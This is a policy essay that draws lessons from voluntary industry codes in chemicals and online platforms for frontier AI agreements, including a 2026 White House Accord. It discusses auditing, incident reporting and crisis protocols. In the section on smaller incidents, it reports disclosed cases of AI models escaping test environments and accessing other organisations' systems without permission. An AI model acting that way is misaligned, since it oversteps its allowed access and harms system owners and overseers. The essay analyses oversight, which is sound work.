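An invented example shows why sanctions matter. Suppose a good name is worth €2 million a year to a company, and keeping its promises costs €1.5 million. A member that keeps its promises gains €500,000, while one that does nothing gains the full €2 million unless it is exposed, when it gains nothing. Keeping promises is therefore at least as profitable as doing nothing only if the chance of exposure is 75% or more. Adding a €4 million fine for members that are exposed lowers that threshold to 25%.

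Most online pledges carry no fine, and companies that break them don't face a high chance of exposure. The hate speech code made exposure much more likely, but only for a few weeks a year and only for what the groups tested.

Strict rules also put companies off joining. Potoski and Prakash describe a trade-off between strictness and size. A larger club is better known, but once everyone belongs, membership no longer distinguishes the good performers. Van 't Veld and Kotchen use a formal model in *Green Clubs* (2010) and also find a tension between free riding and crowding, which makes a club's reputation less valuable. Nash, in *Government Clubs*, shows that government programmes offering the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members. That would make sense if those programmes also require the most of companies.

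The theory fits online pledges imperfectly. Shoppers may pay more for clothes made with less pollution, but few people choose a video app because its owner signed the Christchurch Call. Governments are the more likely audience for these pledges, and they can reward companies with lighter regulation. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of 33/50, a voluntary US programme on toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency had promised participants no special treatment, yet inspections of participants fell by 6.6% while those of other firms rose by 8%.

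Companies can also fail to keep a promise because they don't know how or lack the staff. Potoski and Prakash think this is particularly likely at small firms. If they are right, fining a small file-sharing site for not using a hash database may achieve less than helping it connect to one.

### The chemical industry without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

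The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet the requirement for ongoing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

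King and Lenox could test the programme because US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners were members. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The researchers first weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of plant in each year, they then estimated the expected emissions for a plant of a given size. They compared actual emissions with this estimate to see whether a plant was dirtier or cleaner than its peers. Finally, they averaged the differences for each firm, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked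 the change from year to year.

Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this second method had little data to draw on. The evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

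Looking only at the members could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, because toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly 50% over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Reports on online pledges often have the same weakness, because they describe what signatories did but not whether other companies did it too.

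Larger, better-known and dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers gained most from the protection membership gave them, and that some may have relaxed once outsiders stopped pressing them. Responsible Care might also have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them, in which case comparing members with non-members understates its benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

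The nuclear industry's equivalent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, seems to have done much better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

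### What happened when outsiders began to check

The chemical industry told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. The industry's association made outside certification compulsory for all of Responsible Care from 2005. King's summary for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal government report that credits King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

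Later research on Responsible Care's record before the change was, if anything, more critical. One study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive.

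Certification doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with non-members' plants before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a small improvement.

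One likely reason is that certifiers check how a company manages pollution rather than how much it emits. A plant can have a complete set of procedures and still emit as much as before. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. As with the industry's progress in the 1990s, that reduction can't be credited to the program without a comparison with non-members.

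Results are better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities that had to follow clean air rules, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking those rules by about 25 days a year.

That estimate depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The other three weeks of the estimate come from a model of how the certified facilities would have behaved without the certificate. The adjustment was reasonable because facilities that attracted more inspections were more likely to join. But Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that facilities may also have belonged to other voluntary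 programmes, which could explain some of the improvement.

Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits discouraged companies from ignoring the standard. Such audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care did in its early years, but not why adding certification to Responsible Care achieved so little. Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured different things, since better management can stop a plant from missing a deadline or breaching a permit without reducing its pollution.

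A certificate doesn't guarantee consistent effort. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply with ISO standards, depending partly on whether customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

### When a promise is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves, using data on US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

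The best evidence of change at Telegram is that it gave the authorities far more user data. That is cooperation with the law rather than self-regulation, so the case does not clearly contradict the finding about threats. Nobody has shown that Telegram made equally good use of its membership of the Internet Watch Foundation. A company that joins under threat may do what the authorities demand and treat the voluntary part as a formality.

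Short and Toffel's result on surveillance fits the online evidence much better. Most of the documented improvements in child safety came while eSafety was repeatedly questioning companies, which knew it would keep checking. Companies also handled hate speech reports faster while they knew groups were testing them.

The research is less clear about whether pledges can reform the worst performers. ISO 14001's estimated effect was somewhat larger in the full sample than among facilities with perfect records, which suggests that weaker facilities gained more. But Short and Toffel found that weaker facilities were less likely to follow through on their commitments. X's record also suggests that pledges don't reform poor performers. BitChute improved, but only after Ofcom told it which faults to fix.

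### Where the evidence agrees, and how far to trust it

A signature alone predicts very little, online or in other industries. King's summary of the research names three features of effective programmes, two of which also stand out online. Effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. The third feature is a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. The Christchurch Call and GIFCT both offer one, so a forum is not enough by itself.

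Strict standards and strong monitoring are also poor substitutes for each other. In *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014) compared the rules of more than 400 programmes around the world. They argue that weak monitoring lets companies shirk even when standards are strict, while weak standards allow claims that exceed a programme's results. X's neglect of its promise on attack footage is an online example of such shirking, and GIFCT's undemanding entry rules create a risk of exaggerated claims.

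Outside checks may work better when they examine what a company does rather than its procedures. Testing seemed to improve the handling of hate speech, and the groups that tested the hate speech code recorded what a company did with a particular post. Certification, which looks mainly at procedures, did little for chemical plants. The new audits of the EU's disinformation code could be more like certification, because many of the promises they cover concern measures a company has introduced.

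The online comparison can't establish which feature matters most. The table has only seven pledges, but there would be 128 possible combinations of features even if each were simply present or absent. The features also occur together. The hate speech code had a clear target, outside tests, the Commission's staff and a threat of legislation from early on, so nobody can tell how it would have worked with only two of them. The rows also use different measures of changed behaviour, such as removal rates in one and transparency reports in another.

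Governments and companies also tend to negotiate demanding pledges when legislation is already likely, which makes those pledges look more effective than they are. The same problem affects research on other industries. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and government already saw an industry as unsafe or untrustworthy. Companies in those industries would probably have changed something even without a code.

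Research on the chemical industry can compare companies that joined Responsible Care with those that didn't, because factories had to report their emissions either way. The regular tests for online hate speech cover only platforms that signed the code. If the testers also reported posts to a few platforms that never signed, they could see whether those platforms improved at the same rate.

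## What does this record imply for agreements on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models have signed four main agreements with governments since 2023. Most of these agreements have the same weaknesses as the online pledges: loose wording, little outside checking and no penalty for breaking a promise. The newest, from September 2026, has firm deadlines and calls for outside auditors, but the auditors report to the companies' own boards. The worst harms from frontier AI are also rare or have never happened, so nobody can judge an agreement by counting them, a problem that hardly arises with hate speech.

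### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

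At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it would consider intolerable, based on thresholds it set itself, and how it would keep its models below those thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep it below them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Meta, which refused to sign the code, still has to obey the Act.

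On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is grander than the subject. A presidential order of the same day told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while leaving legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains. The two-page text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

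- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes any problems

The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise about boards is softer, because the White House said only that companies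 "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang and colleagues give the fullest answer. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

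The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The study reports the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right, because with 11 zeros and no perfect scores the average must be below 21%.

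A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers gave no credit without public evidence and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it guards such valuable files. The Brennan Center's ratings of the AI elections accord had the same limitation.

Some of the high scores are just as misleading. The average for marking AI-made audio and images was 92.2%, mainly because companies that made no such material got full marks. The eight that did make it averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point on protecting children for its work with Thorn and NCMEC, despite extending encryption on its services.

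Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, since it published technical reports intended partly to make such commitments easier to keep. But its members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to test models and write up the results. The first seven companies to sign scored higher than the eight that joined two months later (69.0% against 44.6%). Wang and colleagues thought the early signatories' existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem recurs throughout the record of online pledges.

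The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, for example, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The commitments more plausibly led OpenAI and Anthropic to sign agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. No other signatory could show that it had shared non-public information with the government.

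In 2023 the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but only Google and Inflection could show that they had given such a team adequate resources or authority. Five of the Accord's six companies, all except xAI, made that promise. Three years later, in the Accord, they have again promised to empower an internal team. It will be easy for them to prove that they have a team on the payroll by 31 December, but it would be more useful to know whether the team can delay a release.

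Some evidence already suggests that staff warnings are not enough. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. That was months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

### The Seoul frameworks and the promise to stop

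The Seoul commitment to publish a framework is easier to check, because readers can see whether the document exists. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025 it had found 12 frameworks from the 20 companies that had signed by then. These frameworks are outputs, and how much each one restrains a company depends on what the company wrote in it.

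The timing of safety reports has also caused disputes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the March version as experimental, said it was keeping them. A promise to report on release needs to define release, because millions of people can use a model that is labelled experimental.

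A company can change a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, arguing that this would not help if less careful competitors carried on. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision.

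Anthropic's argument is reasonable but incomplete. If one of six developers stops and the other five don't, the world gets much the same models a little later, just as attack footage that one site removes can turn up on another. But everyone knew about competition when the company made the promise. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic dropped this one before anyone could find out whether the company would honour it. Governments should probably assume that a developer will keep a promise to give up a lead over competitors only until keeping it hurts the developer, unless the competitors have to do the same.

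### Outside access, with redactions

Anthropic also provides the best example so far of what an outsider can learn from a developer's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on such data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

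Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic could have kept METR out altogether if it had wanted only praise, but it still decided what the public could see of an assessment of itself.

METR's evaluation of Anthropic went better than the evaluation of the Christchurch Call, where objections from signatories helped to keep the detailed reports unpublished. METR published its main estimate and criticised the company by name. METR's position is still weak, because Anthropic can decline to repeat the exercise and no other developer has to take part. It would help if a second outsider, such as a government body with security clearance, could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were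 justified.

### How the agreements score

The seven features that seemed most relevant to the online pledges can be applied to these agreements too.

| Agreement | Observable act | Outside measurement | Publication | Staff and money | Covers the harm | Cost to leaving | Legal backstop | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Little |
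| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Little |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not known |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Too early |

The EU code has the strongest features, mostly because of the law behind it. The Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers, and the Commission can fine those that break the Act. A company that leaves the code must prove that it complies in some other way. But nobody has yet shown that the code changed what companies do, and a similar link to the law brought no clear jump in the hate speech results.

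The 2023 commitments had no monitoring mechanism, which Wang and colleagues consider their main design flaw. They recommended that future commitments specify what would count as proof, suit each company's business, and include a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The Accord specifies what would count as proof better than its predecessors did, at least for its deadlines. It also concentrates on companies that train advanced models or supply the technology for them. It is hardly better than the 2023 commitments on public proof.

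The Accord gets a "yes" in the first column because hiring an auditor can be observed. It gets only "partly" for measurement because each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, who will check whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". A poorly designed control could pass that check. Certifiers made similar checks at chemical plants, where outside certification had no detectable effect on emissions. The Accord also doesn't require auditors to publish their findings, which go to a board committee, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

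The Accord has some staff behind it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, formally adopted its charter in October. By December the task force had persuaded six companies to accept dates missing from the text they had signed, which is more than the AI elections accord ever achieved.

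But the task force has nothing to threaten them with. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The legal backstop gets "partly" in the table only because existing laws, such as those against computer intrusion, cover some of the harm and California has its own transparency law for frontier developers.

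### Where the comparison with online harms fails

In some ways frontier AI should be easier to oversee than social media. Six signatories include most of the best-known developers, while attack footage can spread through thousands of sites. Developers also take many of the important steps before they release a model. An outsider with access can find out whether and when a company tested a model, and whether it finished before the release. Nobody could check hate speech in this way, because users post it without warning.

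The Accord's coverage still has gaps. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the Accord, and no Chinese developer is part of it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can also remove the model's safeguards and keep running it, whatever the company later promises.

The harder problem is measuring whether an agreement works, because there is no equivalent of a removal rate for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without an agreement and 0.5% with one. Halving the risk would be an extraordinary success. But the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the agreement and 95% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the agreement had worked, and one catastrophe wouldn't prove that it had failed.

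Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing data. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The Accord specifically calls for companies to make sure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

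These incidents are much more useful for measurement than catastrophes. An auditor could record how long a company took to notice each one, how soon it told the owner of the affected system, and whether the same weakness caused another incident. Totals would be less useful because, like totals of child abuse reports, they depend partly on how hard a company looks. A company that doesn't look will have no incidents to report, and Anthropic's four cases don't show that it is four times as careless as a company with one, since it may have looked harder.

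Testing companies without warning would also help. Like the platforms during official hate speech tests, an AI developer that knows when the auditor is coming could make a special effort and have its monitoring fully staffed that week. An auditor could instead plant a harmless simulated breach on an unannounced date and measure how long the company takes to respond. This would show how well the company handles the kind of failure the auditor thought of, but it might not show much about how the company would handle a new kind.

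Incentives differ as well. Removing a hateful post costs a platform very little, but a developer that delays a frontier model for two months can lose customers, investors and perhaps its lead. It therefore has far more money at stake to weigh against any reputation it gains from keeping a pledge. But a disaster at one developer could damage all of them, as the Bhopal accident damaged chemical companies generally, so each has a selfish reason to care how the others behave.

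The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations may be the better model for frontier AI agreements, since it also dealt with rare disasters and a small number of companies. But it was backed by a regulator. AI developers compete fiercely, and the Accord gives their auditors nobody outside the company to tell about problems.

### What would a crisis protocol for AI share?

Anthropic belongs to GIFCT, but GIFCT's protocol covers what attackers post, not what goes wrong inside an AI company. A protocol for frontier AI would have to cover events that have little in common, and a different group would need to hear about each one.

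| Event | What others would need | Who should hear first | Main danger in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into an outside system during a test | How it got out and what it reached | The system's owner, then developers with similar test environments | The details help human attackers |
| A user finds a way round a safeguard that many models share | The prompt, or an explanation of how it works | Other developers | The method leaks before they can block it |
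| Someone steals a model's weights | A way to recognise the files, and signs of how the thief got in | Security agencies and cloud companies | The thief learns what investigators know |
| A model finds a flaw in widely used security software | Enough detail to repair it | The people who maintain the software | Attackers exploit the flaw first |
| A user appears to be planning an attack | The relevant messages and account details | Police | The user is innocent |

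Hashes would help only with the stolen weights, and only a little, since a thief could defeat exact matching by slightly changing the files. For most of the other events, the information that protects people would also help an attacker. GIFCT can safely send a hash to dozens of companies, but anyone who receives a working method for defeating safeguards could misuse it. An AI protocol would therefore need smaller groups of recipients, and participants would sometimes have to warn people that a problem exists before explaining how it works.

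Outsiders can't tell from forum membership whether such sharing takes place. In the study of the 2023 commitments, all 16 companies got credit for belonging to a forum, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Only nine could show that they shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Similarly, fewer companies contribute to Lantern than enrol in it.

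Existing arrangements are also slow compared with the speed of an attack. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. That is soon enough for an investigation, but it would be far too late for another developer whose test environment has the same vulnerability. After the Buffalo attack, even a delay of a few hours gave people time to copy the footage.

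The White House task force has already done something like crisis communication. At the December meeting, the companies and officials discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the methods that keep data and messages secret. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. Agreeing on a message was sensible, because a panic could have done harm. But a protocol would have to settle in advance who learns of such a discovery, in what order, and who decides when to tell the public. The Accord commits the companies to regular meetings about standards, but it contains no procedure for them to alert one another between meetings.

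Reports about individual users would need the most caution. Suppose a man asks one company's chatbot detailed questions about the layout of a school and the timing of police responses. The company closes his account, and he opens one with a competitor that knows nothing about him. A shared warning might prevent an attack, but it might also make a crime novelist a suspect across the industry, the kind of error that BSR warned about when it examined Lantern. Only a human could sensibly judge most of these conversations, and the police could find out more easily than a rival company whether the man owns a gun. A protocol should probably send urgent cases to the police and let developers share only general patterns with each other.

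### Pledges or law?

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they already exist, while legislation can be blocked or slow. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI out of date. The Accord's first deadlines come three months after the signing, while Ofcom took about 20 months to add a single crisis measure to its codes.

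Flexibility is valuable in a field like this. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and can work across countries with different legal systems. A law that specified today's safety tests in detail might require useless ones in two years. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start".

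It is less clear what the Accord is a start towards. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but set no condition that would trigger this. They face no consequences if they miss the December deadline, and nothing in the Accord restrains a developer that did not sign.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Liability has already begun to matter. The claimants suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack argue that it can't escape responsibility by saying its AI acted autonomously, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such cases may lead companies to take ordinary intrusions seriously. They are less likely to deter the gravest harms, because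 a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a court can act only after the harm has occurred.

Regulation could deal with the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its promise, because a developer may be willing to wait for safety tests if its competitors must wait too. Several of the executives who signed the Accord had called for slower development, which suggests they would accept some common limits. A law would also reach companies that never volunteer, as the EU's rules on terrorist content reached Telegram.

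Still, regulation can be slow. By the end of a dispute as long as eSafety's with X, an AI developer would have replaced the model in question several times.

The law does not need to cover everything the Accord does, because the two approaches are good at different things. It could leave the choice of tests and controls to companies and their agreements, because methods will keep changing, and require companies to meet a few basic duties: give a qualified outside auditor access before release, report serious incidents by a deadline, and publish the auditor's conclusion. A regulator would also need the power to delay a release when the auditor finds a serious fault, because a fine may come long after the model is released.

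Even without a law, the six companies could improve the Accord at little expense while they are hiring their auditors. Each contract could let the auditor publish a short opinion that the company may not edit, with sensitive evidence in a separate annex for the government. It could also require the auditor to tell the task force if the company doesn't fix a serious fault. If a company refused both terms, the public would have some reason to doubt its audit before it began.
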